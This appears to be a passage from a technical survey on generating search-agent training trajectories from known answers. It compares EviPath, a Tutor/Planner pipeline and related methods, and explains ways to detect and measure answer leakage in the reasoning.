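Researchers generated reasoning from known answers before they applied the practice to search agents. In STaR, a 2022 method for training a model on its own reasoning, Zelikman and colleagues had the model attempt each question and kept the reasoning that reached the right answer. They gave the model the correct answer as a hint only on questions it had failed, then asked for reasoning that led to that answer, a step they called rationalization. They removed the hint before training, so the model was trained as if it had produced the reasoning unaided.

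In *From Evidence to Trajectory*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the generator both the gold answer and the supporting evidence throughout the search, for every question. The generator is the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They call their method, EviPath, "abductive" because it starts from a question and its answer and reasons backwards to a search that would connect them.

The generator first breaks the question into sub-questions, using the evidence to work out which depends on which. At each step, it writes a thought and one or more search queries. For each query, it derives the intermediate answer from the gold evidence, and a similarity measure picks out the sentences that support this answer. Finally, the generator writes reasoning that appears to find those sentences among distracting ones. The passages that come with the dataset replace search engine results, so the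 right evidence is always present.

The planning prompts used for training omit the gold answer and evidence, but the text that the student copies still depends on them. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the thought at step $i$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_i = f_{\text{think}}(s_i, a, \hat{\mathcal{F}})$$

where $s_i$ is the search so far, $a$ the gold answer and $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ the gold evidence. The function that writes the queries has the same two extra inputs.

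As a partial safeguard, EviPath lets sub-questions in the initial plan stay vague until an earlier answer supplies a name. For the Oberoi question, a good plan would ask which hotel company the family belongs to and then where "that company" has its head office. But the formula doesn't guarantee this, and a generator given the evidence could just as easily write "The Oberoi Group" at the start.

A plan with no premature names can still be unrealistic, because the generator already knew its route would work. Li and colleagues consider EviPath's low number of reasoning steps an advantage, but it means the student rarely sees a search fail, though its own searches sometimes will. The trained agent's $F_1$ score was 11.1 points lower on HotpotQA and 17.3 points lower on MuSiQue, a dataset of two- to four-step questions, when it used ordinary retrieval than when it was given the right passages.

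The EviPath paper also contrasts its method with "post-hoc" rationales because the method produces search queries and intermediate answers as well as an explanation. The format does differ, but the reasoning is still post-hoc rationalization as Peng and colleagues use the term.

### What access to the answer buys

The strongest argument for EviPath is its yield. It produced valid planning records for 95.6% of HotpotQA questions and 90.2% of MuSiQue questions, and about 265,000 trajectories in all. The rate varied little with difficulty. On MuSiQue, it was 89.8% for two-step questions and 94.4% for four-step ones. A valid record isn't necessarily sound, but selecting from blind attempts can't match this coverage. If a blind generator solves a question 5% of the time, it needs 20 attempts on average for each correct trajectory, and 59 for a 95% chance of at least one.

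A related argument for answer access is that training may need fewer samples. Li and colleagues report that about 36,000 EviPath trajectories brought an agent within roughly 1% of its final performance on the two larger datasets. They estimate that Graph-R1, a search agent trained with RL, needed about 460,000 sampled attempts. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the EviPath trajectories and a much smaller one made the RL attempts. But small models have particular trouble with RL, because they may never find a correct search. Answer access can also improve accuracy. When the same small model generated both kinds of data, students trained on answer-aware data outscored those trained on blind data on HotpotQA.

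Two of OpenResearcher's results weaken the case for giving the generator the answer. Its blind attempts took 5.76 million searches, which would have cost between $5,760 and $28,800 through commercial services, or about 6 to 30 cents per attempt. OpenResearcher avoided that fee by using a local search engine, although running the model still costs money. And if failed attempts train a student model as well as successful ones, a low success rate wastes much less than it appears to.

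The strongest argument for letting the generator know the answer is that it can cover the hardest questions. A builder who keeps failed attempts has examples for these questions, but none that shows how to reach the answer. But leaked knowledge is also likely to do the most harm on these questions, because the student can't supply that knowledge from memory.

It therefore makes sense to start with blind attempts and add help only for questions that remain unsolved, much as STaR did. Labelling each trajectory with the help it received would let the builder check the assisted ones more strictly, or drop them later. Another option is to split the work between an answer-aware Tutor and an answer-blind Planner, as Salemi and colleagues did.

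| Use of the answer | When to choose it | What to remove before training | What may remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; keep all well-formed attempts | The generator is strong and searches competently | Nothing | Wrong answers and aimless searches | Running the attempts |
| Select finished attempts | The generator solves a fair share of the questions | Lucky guesses, with a check of the process | Some guesses; too few hard questions | Discarded attempts |
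| Boost the right documents in search | The generator's queries are sensible but the evidence ranks too low | Trajectories that fall apart when rerun on the ordinary engine | Vague queries that work too well; few failed searches | A private search engine and a known path to the answer |
| Insert guiding queries during RL | The agent gets stuck and RL has little to reward | Inserted queries, by leaving them out of the loss | Credit for unproductive turns before the hint | A tree of facts and prepared queries for each question |
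| Write the search from the answer and evidence | Blind attempts nearly always fail, or the dataset already marks the evidence | The answer and evidence in the prompt, and any step that names an entity too early | A route chosen in hindsight; no dead ends | Checking every step for leaks |

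## Building demonstrations with an answer-aware Tutor and an answer-blind Planner

A builder can use the answer to find a good search without showing the answer to the model that drafts the reasoning. In the pipeline of Salemi and colleagues, the answer-aware Tutor looks for a chain of searches that leads to the gold answer, and the answer-blind Planner drafts the reasoning of an agent that hasn't found the answer yet.

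*IdeaTrail* (2026) uses a similar division to generate records of how a scientific research proposal might have come about. It calls the difficulty the "hindsight problem". Many different investigations could have led to the same proposal, and a model that can see the proposal may write early steps that rely on methods or terminology from the end. An Advisor uses the finished proposal to set constraints and check the work, while a separate Generator writes the record in chronological order.

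Salemi and colleagues used one model, Qwen3.5-27B, as both Tutor and Planner, with different instructions for each role, to make 10,000 trajectories. Half of the questions come from HotpotQA and half from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries that usually need only one passage. A question that needs only one search has no bridge entity to find, so for much of the data the pipeline is simpler than described below. The two training sets contain about 170,000 questions, so the pipeline could reject most of them and still produce enough data.

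### From the answer back to the question

The Tutor first splits the question into one to three sub-questions, in the order an agent would have to solve them. The answer to the last one must be the gold answer. The Tutor doesn't write down the intermediate answers yet, because it will extract them from documents later. Each sub-question and its search make up one hop.

The prompts illustrate several stages with the Oberoi question, and the rest are easy to fill in. The first sub-question is "Which hotel company is the Oberoi family part of?" A suitable second would be "In what city does the Oberoi family's hotel company have its head office?"

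The Tutor starts with the last hop, where the target is "Delhi". It has to write a shell command that retrieves a passage supporting this target. The worked example has this command for the hop:

```
rg -F 'Oberoi Group' corpus.jsonl | rg -F 'head office' | head -n 3
```

The corpus file has one passage per line, and `rg` prints the lines that contain a given string. The command therefore finds passages that contain "Oberoi Group", keeps those that also contain "head office", and prints the first three.

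Under a rule called target masking, the command must not use the target or any of its known aliases as a search term. Without this rule, the Tutor could search for "Oberoi" together with "Delhi" and find the passage almost immediately, but the student would then learn to search for answers it doesn't have.

After the command runs, the Tutor checks whether the output clearly supports the target. A passing mention doesn't count, and neither does a different entity with a similar name. If the output fails the check, the Tutor gets the output and the reason it failed, then tries again. Its instructions suggest dropping a filter, shortening a phrase, or using a synonym such as "headquartered in" for "head office". Each hop gets up to five tries, with slightly more randomness in the model's output each time. If all five fail, the pipeline drops the question.

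Once the Tutor has a passage about the head office, it searches that passage for the bridge entity, The Oberoi Group, which answers the previous sub-question. It also collects other names for the company, but only those in the passage. The company becomes the new target, and its names become the new forbidden terms.

The Tutor then repeats the process for the first hop. The prompt lists five possible searches for it:

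| Search terms | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Oberoi Group" | No | This is the target |
| "The Oberoi" | No | This is nearly the same as the target |
| "Oberoi family" and "hotel" | Yes | Both terms come from the question |
| "Oberoi family" and "hospitality" | Yes | "Hospitality" is a reasonable guess from "hotel" |
| "Oberoi family" | Yes | The search is broad, but uses only the question |

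Working backward lets the Tutor check every hop. Starting from "Delhi", it can find the passage about the head office, get the company's name from it, and test whether a search about the family leads to that name. If it started from the question, it would not yet know which company the first search should find.

The command for the last hop contains "Oberoi Group", but the pipeline has not yet extracted that name when the Tutor writes the command. On the first try, the Tutor has only the second sub-question and the target, and neither necessarily names the company. The Tutor must therefore recall the name from its training or find it in the output of a failed try. If the company is obscure, the Tutor may do neither, and the pipeline then drops the question. The remaining questions probably favor entities that a 27-billion-parameter model can recall from its training.

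### From the question forward to the answer

The pipeline now reverses the chain, so that the search for the family's company comes first. It builds the demonstration one hop at a time.

At each hop, the Planner receives the question and the record so far, then drafts reasoning and a command. At the first hop it has only the question. It might reasonably propose a search for "Oberoi family" and "headquarters", but the Tutor has already chosen "Oberoi family" and "hotel".

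The Tutor then edits the Planner's reasoning so that it leads to the command already in the chain. The Tutor must keep the reasoning within the information frontier, but may include guesses about where the answer is, as long as it presents them as guesses. It is supposed to stay close to the Planner's draft if the draft is on track, and to rewrite it freely otherwise. The pipeline records the edited reasoning, the Tutor's command and the result, and discards the Planner's command.

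At the first hop, the agent must not name the Oberoi Group in its reasoning. In the editing prompt's clean version, the agent reasons that some passages probably mention the family in connection with hotels, which gives it a reason to search for both terms. At the second hop, the agent can name the company because the first result contained the name. A leak here might be "The Oberoi Group is based in Delhi, so I'll confirm its head office." In the clean version, the agent notes that the last result identified the company and searches for its name with "head office".

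When the chain ends, the Planner receives the whole record and an instruction to write a final answer, which should be "Delhi" for the Oberoi question. The pipeline keeps the trajectory if this answer shares at least one word with the gold answer and the Tutor, now acting as a judge, finds no step that relies on facts the agent had not yet seen.

A two-hop question takes 12 model calls if the first command works at both hops, and 28 if each hop needs all five tries. The number of calls is fairly predictable compared with blind sampling, where a hard question can take any number of attempts.

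The pipeline also has an advantage over EviPath, which supplies the right passages directly. The pipeline runs every command in its chain on the corpus the student will search, so the student can issue the same command and get the same result.

### What "answer-blind" covers

The Planner never has the gold answer in its prompt, but it writes fairly little of what the student copies.

| Part of the demonstration | Does the answer influence it? | What reaches the student |
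|---|---|---|
| Number and order of searches | Yes, through the Tutor's sub-questions | The full sequence |
| Planner's draft commands | No | Nothing |
| Commands in the chain | Yes, the Tutor writes them with the target in view | Every command, word for word |
| Planner's draft reasoning | Not directly | Whatever the Tutor keeps |
| Edited reasoning | Yes, the Tutor has the next command and a preview of its result | All of it |
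| Decision to stop searching | Yes, the agent stops when the Tutor's chain ends | The stopping point |
| Final answer and its reasoning | Not directly | All of it |

Some entries are marked "not directly" because the Planner works from a record that the Tutor has shaped. By the second hop, the Planner already has a result naming The Oberoi Group that its own command might never have found. It can still legitimately use the name, since the student would also have seen it by then. But the Planner's drafts can't show how a blind agent copes after its own search has gone wrong.

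The Tutor knows the answer whenever it chooses an action. In the earlier notation, the student therefore learns commands from $p(a \mid h, y)$, though masking excludes some of the worst ones. The reasoning is also post-hoc rationalization, because the Tutor writes it to justify a command it has already chosen. The editing prompt is designed to keep the text from reading like a justification written afterwards, which improves the style but doesn't change how the reasoning was produced.

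Two of the three sample trajectories that Salemi and colleagues print include searches that look like products of this process. In one, the question is which country contains both Fetteresso Castle and Cowie Castle. After two searches, the agent has found that both are in Scotland, but it runs a third search for a passage that mentions them together, on the grounds that it hasn't yet seen one. In the other, the question is which actress played a character in *The Lady Vanishes* and another in *Sense8*. The second search finds the answer, and the agent notes in its reasoning that this seems to answer the question. It then searches for the first character again, in case a different production exists.

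The simplest explanation is that the Tutor's chain had three hops, so the edited reasoning had to give a reason for a third command, though a careful agent might sometimes make such checks too. The paper doesn't print the Planner's drafts, so we can't tell whether the Planner tried to stop earlier. A student trained on many such examples could learn to run one more search after it has the answer. This is roughly the opposite of the skipped verification that the averaging argument predicts, although a search that can't change the answer verifies little.

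The preview is a more obvious risk. When the Tutor edits the reasoning for the first hop, it can already read part of the passage that the command will return. The prompt describes the preview as context only and forbids giving the answer to the current step, but the model still has to write what it expects to find with part of the result already in its context. It might write that the relevant passage probably discusses the family's shareholding, though an agent that had seen only the question would be unlikely to guess this.

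A rule against particular names can't catch every way the answer influences reasoning. Peng and colleagues point out that the answer can steer a piece of reasoning throughout without any of its words appearing there. They propose measuring this influence by how much the model's certainty about each next word increases when it is given the answer. A masked command can have the same problem. "Hotel" and "hospitality" are both fair guesses from the question, but a Tutor with access to the later passages may have evidence of which is more likely to work.

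The preview of the result seems easy to remove. The Tutor can explain why someone would run a search from the command alone, since the command shows what the agent is looking for. Without the preview, the edits might be a little less apt, but the Tutor could no longer work the result into the reasoning, so the change would be worth testing on a few hundred questions.

Using the same model for both roles also makes the Planner less answer-blind. The Planner may have learned of The Oberoi Group in pretraining and name it in the first draft, and the Tutor then has to remove the name. If the Tutor misses it, the students are trained on a name that a 27-billion-parameter model could recall but that the students in these experiments, with 9 billion and 4 billion parameters, perhaps couldn't.

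### Searches that always work

The Tutor may need several commands to find a supporting passage, but Algorithm 1, the paper's outline of the pipeline, keeps only the one that worked. The student therefore sees a successful command at every hop.

Suppose each command has a 40% chance of success, independently of the others. With five tries per hop, the Tutor completes a hop about 92% of the time and a two-hop chain about 85%. In the resulting demonstrations, every search works on the first try. A student that writes equally good commands would get through both hops without a failure only 16% of the time. In the other 84% of cases, it would have to recover from a failed search without having seen an example of recovery.

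The 40% is only an illustration, but the gap exists whenever commands sometimes fail, even if the masking works perfectly.

The instructions for the judge suggest that the builders considered this problem. They describe a turn that fails on purpose, tagged "self-correction", and a later turn that recovers from it. The judge is supposed to accept a wrong command in the first and let the second use the failed output as evidence. But Algorithm 1 has no step that would create either kind of turn, and none of the three sample trajectories includes a failed search. The tags may belong to another version of the pipeline. It is unclear from the paper whether any of the 10,000 trajectories contain such turns, so anyone who wants to reuse the data should count the failed searches first.

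Whenever the Tutor needs more than one try, the pipeline already has the material for such turns in the failed command, its output, and the explanation of what went wrong. A builder could add some of these to the record and have the edited reasoning respond to the failure. The failed commands would still come from an answer-aware model, but the student would at least see what an unhelpful result looks like and how to reword a search.

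The demonstrations are also short. The Tutor may use at most three sub-questions, so under Algorithm 1 no demonstration has more than three searches. This is usually enough for HotpotQA, but BrowseComp-Plus questions need many more searches, and Salemi and colleagues allow the agent up to 16 turns on them. The student has to learn from RL or its pretraining how to continue past the third search.

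### What the safeguards let through

Target masking covers only the current hop. When the Tutor writes the first search for the Oberoi question, its forbidden terms are The Oberoi Group and that company's other names, but not "Delhi", which appears in a passage the Tutor has just retrieved. A search for "Oberoi family" and "Delhi" would therefore be allowed. The prompt also states that the agent won't know the answer, which may be enough to discourage such a search, but it would be safer to forbid the targets of all later hops as well, since the Tutor already has them when it writes the first search.

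The list of aliases has gaps too. It includes only names that appear in the retrieved passage, and it is empty for the gold answer. To avoid searching for "New Delhi", the Tutor would have to recognise it as a close paraphrase of "Delhi". The mask also doesn't cover related entities, such as the group's parent company, EIH Ltd. If the Tutor recalled that name, it could search for it, even though a blind agent would have no reason to.

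In Algorithm 1, the Tutor's instructions include the forbidden terms, but no separate step checks the finished command for them. A few lines of code could reject any command that contains a forbidden string. This would prevent verbatim leaks, though it wouldn't catch paraphrases.

Masking can also block legitimate searches. If a question asks which of two named magazines is older, the gold answer is one of the two names. A blind agent would look up both magazines, but on the final hop the masked Tutor can't use the name of the correct one, so it may have to search only for the other. A student could then learn to search for the wrong magazine. For questions like this, the mask should probably allow any term that appears in the question.

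The document check confirms that the evidence exists and that the command finds it. This removes searches that sound sensible but return nothing useful. It doesn't test whether an answer-blind agent would likely have thought of the command.

Reversal puts the hops in the right order, but it doesn't guarantee that each term appears before the agent uses it. The Tutor wrote the second command before it looked for the first passage. If that passage refers to the company only by another name, which the check accepts as an alias, the second command may still use "Oberoi Group", a name the agent has not yet seen. Salemi and colleagues argue that the trajectories match how the agent behaves in use because the hops are in the right order, but this claim is too strong.

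This can also happen in a more ordinary way, when the Tutor's second command includes a detail that helps narrow the search but isn't in the first result. A simple program can flag many such cases by checking whether the words in each command appear in the question or an earlier result. Synonyms and common knowledge would cause some false alarms, so a model or a person would have to review the flagged commands.

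The answer filter is loose. It accepts any $F_1$ score above zero, so one shared word is enough. This works well for "Delhi", because a wrong city would normally share no words with it, but longer answers are more of a problem. In one of the paper's case studies, the gold answer is "Rockstar San Diego", a game studio, and a competing agent answers "Rockstar Games", the parent company. Salemi and colleagues count this as wrong, but it would pass the filter because the shared word "Rockstar" gives it a score of 0.4. The judge might not catch it either, since the judge doesn't receive the gold answer and the parent company could easily appear in a search result. A threshold of 0.5 would reject "Rockstar Games" and still accept "New Delhi" for "Delhi", which scores 2/3. That threshold wouldn't be right for every answer, but it would be stricter with almost no downside.

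The final judge has to catch whatever the earlier stages missed. It checks both the reasoning and the commands, and is instructed to reject a trajectory when in doubt, which is sensible with so many spare questions. However, the same model wrote the commands and edited the reasoning, so it may well miss the same errors as a judge. If it wrongly treats a fact as common knowledge when writing a command, it will probably do so again when judging the result.

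### Keeping more of the blind agent's own steps

Most of these limits come from replacing every command with the Tutor's. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes a less intrusive method for agents that fix software bugs. Each bug comes with a developer's patch, which serves as the gold answer. The method uses the patch to work out what an agent must discover before it can write the fix, and in what order. Each discovery must come from an action that an agent could think of without seeing the patch.

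A blinded solver, which never receives the patch, then writes several continuations of the attempt. The pipeline may replace at most one step in each continuation, to steer it towards something the solver is ready to discover. It checks that what the solver has seen so far supports each step, and keeps the shortest continuation that makes enough progress. A step gets no credit for progress if it establishes a fact before that fact's prerequisites. The attempt enters the training data only if the final patch passes the tests.

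Most of the actions in these demonstrations therefore come from a solver that didn't have the answer. The data still aren't fully blind, because the answer affects which continuations survive. On a benchmark of real software bugs, students trained this way solved up to 10.8 percentage points more of them than students trained on attempts selected only for passing the tests. That comparison supports using the patch to choose and adjust steps. It doesn't show that keeping the solver's own steps is better than replacing them all, because neither group trained on fully replaced steps.

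The same idea would be fairly easy to try with a Tutor and a Planner. After the backward phase, the pipeline has a target for every hop, so it can run the Planner's command first and check whether the result supports that target. If it does, the pipeline can keep the Planner's command and reasoning unchanged. If it doesn't, the pipeline can keep the failed search in the record and add the Tutor's command after it as the recovery.

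On the Oberoi question, the Planner's search for the family and "headquarters" might return nothing useful. The student would see that failed search, then the Tutor's search for the family and "hotel", which finds the company. This requires one extra search and one extra check per hop, but the Tutor would choose the action only where the Planner had failed. The builder could then measure how much of the data depends on knowing the answer by the share of hops that needed the Tutor's help.

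## Checking trajectories for knowledge the agent could not have had

Some leaks will probably get through however a builder makes demonstrations, so the finished trajectories need an audit. It makes sense to start with the checks that need very little compute and save the heavier ones for what remains. A text search finds names that appear before the agent could have known them. A judge model can also recognise facts that nobody listed in advance. Comparing a model's predictions with and without the answer can detect the answer's influence even when the wording doesn't reveal it.

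### Looking for the answer as text

The simplest check is a program that searches the agent's reasoning and command at each turn of a trajectory for the gold answer and its aliases. It flags any match that doesn't also appear in the question or earlier results. For the Oberoi question, it would flag "Delhi" in either of the first two turns, because the passage containing that word arrives only after the second search.

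The list should also include intermediate answers such as "The Oberoi Group", which a pipeline that works backward from the answer has already recorded.

Matching text works best when an answer has only one written form. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which studies how one model's reasoning helps another, looks for the point where the reasoning first reveals the answer. For competition mathematics, where every answer is an integer, a program searches for the answer as a separate number, so that 16 doesn't match 2016. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, a judge model finds that point instead, and the researchers inspected 50 examples from each dataset by hand to check the judge's reliability.

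A text search for the answer misses paraphrases such as "India's capital" and any alias that isn't on the list. It also can't detect when the answer influenced a query but doesn't appear in it, as in the Tutor's choice between "hotel" and "hospitality". It doesn't help when the answer is "yes" or one of two names in the question.

It also flags names that the generator remembered. The frontier rule forbids those too, but a builder who wants to measure the damage from answer access has to separate them from names that came from the answer. Forecasting research has the same problem. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) studies tests in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened, and proves that test scores alone can't separate leaked outcomes from real skill. One of its solutions is a matched control known to be free of leakage.

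For search data, the control could be blind attempts by the same model at the same questions. If the answer-aware data name the right company too early on 30% of questions and the blind attempts do so on 12%, the answer accounts for roughly 18 percentage points. The control must include failed blind attempts, because keeping only the successful ones would favor attempts that happened to guess the company and so overstate how often blind attempts name it too early.

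### The coherence judge

Salemi and colleagues' final filter is a model that reads the question and the whole trajectory. It applies four checks to every turn and rejects the trajectory if any check fails. The prompt gives a failing example for each check.

| What the judge checks | When the trajectory fails | Failing example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | It names a fact from beyond the information frontier | The agent plans to look up the Oberoi Group's headquarters when it has seen only the words "Oberoi family" |
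| Command | It contains a search term from beyond the frontier | The question asks for the length of a track, and the agent searches for "6.213" before any result has given a number |
| Match between reasoning and action | The reasoning declares the question answered, but the agent runs another command | The agent concludes that the answer is Amy Jo Johnson and that it needs no more searches, then searches again |
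| Final answer | No earlier result states it or clearly supports it | The agent answers "Roseau, Minnesota", but no result supports that location |

The judge returns a verdict, the first turn that failed, the check that turn failed, and a one-sentence reason. These details are worth keeping because having many failures at the first turn suggests a different fault in the pipeline than having many unsupported final answers.

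The checks on reasoning and commands depend on what counts as common knowledge. The prompt allows the fact that the Second World War ended in 1945, but not the name of Brazil's captain at the 2002 World Cup. Many facts fall in between. In one accepted trajectory, the question mentions the 34th US president, and the agent uses its first search to identify Eisenhower, whom plenty of readers could have named. Searching is a reasonable choice for training data, but two judges could easily disagree about such a case.

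The check on matching actions is easier to get around. In the accepted trajectory about *The Lady Vanishes*, the agent says only that a result "appears to answer the question directly" before running an unnecessary last search. If it had said outright that the question was answered, the trajectory should have failed the check. The check therefore partly selects for hedged wording, and a student could learn to sound unsure before a search it doesn't need.

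Rejecting trajectories when in doubt lets fewer leaks through but discards more clean trajectories. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidate trajectories contain a leak. A judge that catches 80% of the leaks and wrongly rejects 10% of the clean trajectories passes 760, about 5% of which contain a leak. A stricter judge that catches 90% of the leaks but wrongly rejects 30% of the clean trajectories passes 580, about 3% of which contain a leak. With so many spare questions, the stricter judge is the better choice.

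This arithmetic assumes that every leak is equally easy to catch, which is too optimistic when the same model writes and judges the trajectories. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judge models overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Switching to another judge may not be enough, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that all nine judges it tested gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. Both studies measured how judges grade answers to questions, not how often they miss leaks, but the risk seems similar.

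### Helping and testing the judge

The judge used by Salemi and colleagues doesn't receive the gold answer, so it has to infer which facts came too early. By contrast, *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) gives its judge the correct answer to a mathematics problem and a single hint. The judge decides only whether the hint states that answer or something mathematically equivalent, and its instructions tell it not to solve the problem.

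A judge of search data could receive the answer to every sub-question in the same way. This should be safe, because the student never sees what the judge writes. The judge could then look for specific facts, including paraphrases of them that a text search would miss. The judge should also keep the general instruction about the frontier, since a leak can involve a fact that isn't among those answers.

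A builder can measure how well the judge works by planting leaks. Zhang and Stadie tested their estimators on pairs of models, after deliberately contaminating one model in each pair. The estimators detected the contamination, tracked its amount and found none on clean questions. For a search agent, a builder could replace "the family's hotel company" with "The Oberoi Group" in the first turn of some blind trajectories. The share of altered trajectories that the judge rejects is its detection rate for this kind of leak, and the share of unaltered ones it rejects is a rough false-alarm rate. This false-alarm rate will be somewhat too high, because some blind attempts do name things from memory. The planted leaks should also vary in subtlety, or the test will only show that the judge can catch obvious ones.

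A single verdict per trajectory also treats every leak alike. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a forecaster's explanation into separate claims and estimate when each one first became public. A claim leaks if that date is later than the date from which the model is supposed to be forecasting. They then weight each claim by its effect on the forecast:

$$\text{weighted leakage} = \frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

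Here $\ell_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ leaks and 0 otherwise. The weight $\phi_i$ is the claim's Shapley value, the average change in the forecast when the claim is added to different combinations of the others. If three claims have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the second leaks, the weighted leakage is 30%.

A test of this measure used questions about events after every model's training cutoff, whose outcomes the models could not have memorised. Without search, the measure was between 0.2% and 0.6% on these questions, and between 0.8% and 5.2% on older questions with the same prompts.

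The idea adapts fairly easily to search. A checker would date each claim by the first turn whose result supports it, instead of by a publication date, and weight it by its effect on the next command. Mentioning The Oberoi Group before any result supports it would count for more if the agent's next command searched for that company than if the mention were a passing remark.

### Three measures of dependence on the answer

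Peng and colleagues measure anchoring, their term for how much written reasoning depends on an answer its writer could see. In the formulas below, $q$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $R$ the reasoning.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the reasoning. It ignores words that are already in the question and gives rarer words more weight:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\min\big(\text{tf}_R(w),\, \text{tf}_y(w)\big)}{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\text{tf}_y(w)}$$

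The sums cover the answer's distinctive words, meaning content words that are not in the question. $\text{tf}$ is the number of times a word occurs in a text, and $\text{idf}$ is larger for rarer words. If the distinctive words are "Delhi" with weight 3 and "capital" with weight 1, reasoning that contains only "Delhi" scores 3/4.

This measure is a graded version of the text search. It suits the long responses that Peng and colleagues used as answers, but is less suited to search data. A successful search for the Oberoi company's head office ends with "Delhi", so the trajectory would score 1 even if every step were clean. To avoid this, a builder would have to count only the answer words that appear before a search result has supplied them.

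Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about the next token as it goes through the reasoning:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid q, y, R_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The entropy $H$ is high when many next tokens seem possible and zero when only one does. The model reads the same text twice, once without the answer and once with it, and the score is the average drop in entropy. Here is an invented example in bits, with each word treated as one token:

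| Next word | Entropy without the answer | Entropy with the answer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| for | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Oberoi | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Group | 3.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| office | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The drops add up to 3.0 bits, so the score is 3.0/5 = 0.6 bits per token. Nearly all of it comes from "Group", where a model without the answer could just as well have predicted "family" or "hotels". If those five words were part of a 100-word paragraph that was otherwise unaffected, the score would be only 0.03, so an average can hide a serious leak in a single name. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measured only five points in each piece of reasoning, which is reasonable for comparing large sets but could easily miss such a name in any one trajectory.

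Entropy can also stay almost the same when the model's prediction changes completely. For example, a model might be 95% sure of the wrong company without the answer and 95% sure of the right one with it.

Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and measures how much the reasoning helps a model predict the answer. Let $\ell(y \mid \cdot)$ be the average log-probability, in bits, of the answer's tokens:

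$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{prob}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\ell(y \mid q, R) - \ell(y \mid q)}{-\ell(y \mid q)}\right)$$

If the answer takes 4 bits per token to encode given only the question, and 1 bit per token after the reasoning, the score is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. Clipping keeps the score between 0 and 1. Good reasoning should make the answer easier to predict, so a high score alone isn't a fault. In a search trajectory, it matters when the answer becomes predictable, because the agent's reasoning should barely help predict it at the first turn, before any results have arrived.

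### Hiding the answer and outlining first

Peng and colleagues took questions from LMArena, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and had a strong model prepare polished responses. They then showed each response to a 4-billion-parameter model and had it write reasoning for that response. In the neutral prompt, they asked it only to explain how to reach the response. In a second prompt, they repeatedly forbade it to state or hint at the response in its explanation. In a third, they added a threat of severe punishment.

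The paper's method, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning (SSR), first has the model write an outline. Each step gets one of eight labels, such as "plan", "retrieve", "infer" or "backtrack", and a short description that leaves out results, so a step would read "calculate the ratio" and never "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from this outline.

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
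|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

These scores are rescaled. For the trajectory and probabilistic measures, 0 is the average for reasoning written without the answer and 50 is the median of the four methods, so the numbers aren't percentages and can't be compared across columns. On the original scale, trajectory anchoring rose from 0.315 to 0.347 when the model had to hide the answer. It was 0.023 for reasoning written without the answer.

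The ban therefore removed a few of the answer's words but left the reasoning far more dependent on the answer than blind reasoning was. It is less certain whether the ban made this dependence worse. On a second model, with 8 billion parameters, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, and on the first model, two other versions of the ban scored slightly below the neutral prompt. An earlier measure, based on how entropy varies along the text, had also seemed to show an increase, but Peng and colleagues found that the increase largely disappeared when they recalibrated the measure against blind reasoning, and they dropped the measure. They also asked two judge models how answer-driven the reasoning looked. One rated the reasoning written under the ban slightly worse than the neutral version, and the other rated it slightly better.

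Outlining helps more, and it helps on both models, where trajectory anchoring fell to 33.3 and 43.4. Some of this improvement may come from the SSR prompt's long instructions on how to develop each paragraph.

The answer stays in context during both stages of SSR, so the writer is not blind to it. Peng and colleagues prove a limit only on the information that passes through the outline. Each label can carry at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, so eight labels can carry up to 24 bits, plus whatever leaks through the descriptions. This limit is loose, because 24 bits are enough in principle to pick out one answer from more than 16 million. The evidence that SSR reduces anchoring is experimental.

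SSR could also fall short early in a trajectory, which is where it matters most for search. Peng and colleagues measured how much the reasoning revealed about the answer at several points. After the first tenth of the text, the SSR reasoning had revealed about twice as much as the neutral version (0.035 bits against 0.018), although it had revealed less by the end (0.111 against 0.141). The lower total may be what matters for written reasoning, but a search agent couldn't have had that information about the answer so early.

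### The comparison with thought suppression

Peng and colleagues suggest that when a model has to hide an answer, it must keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it, and this affects everything it writes. They compare this to people told not to think of a white bear, who tend to think of one, perhaps because they have to keep checking whether they are. An outline would help by giving the model something else to follow.

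The paper labels this interpretation a hypothesis. If it is correct, a model under a ban should, for example, attend more to the answer's text, and the answer should be easier to detect in the model's internal activations. The paper leaves those tests to future work.

Related experiments support part of the idea. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told models not to mention certain concepts. The main model obeyed, but the concepts remained detectable in its activations, and its text was slightly closer to them in meaning than when the prompt hadn't raised them. The ban didn't fully backfire, because concepts were generally more detectable when the model was asked to include them. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models and found that forbidding a word generally made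 it more likely, though one of the larger models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no such effect.

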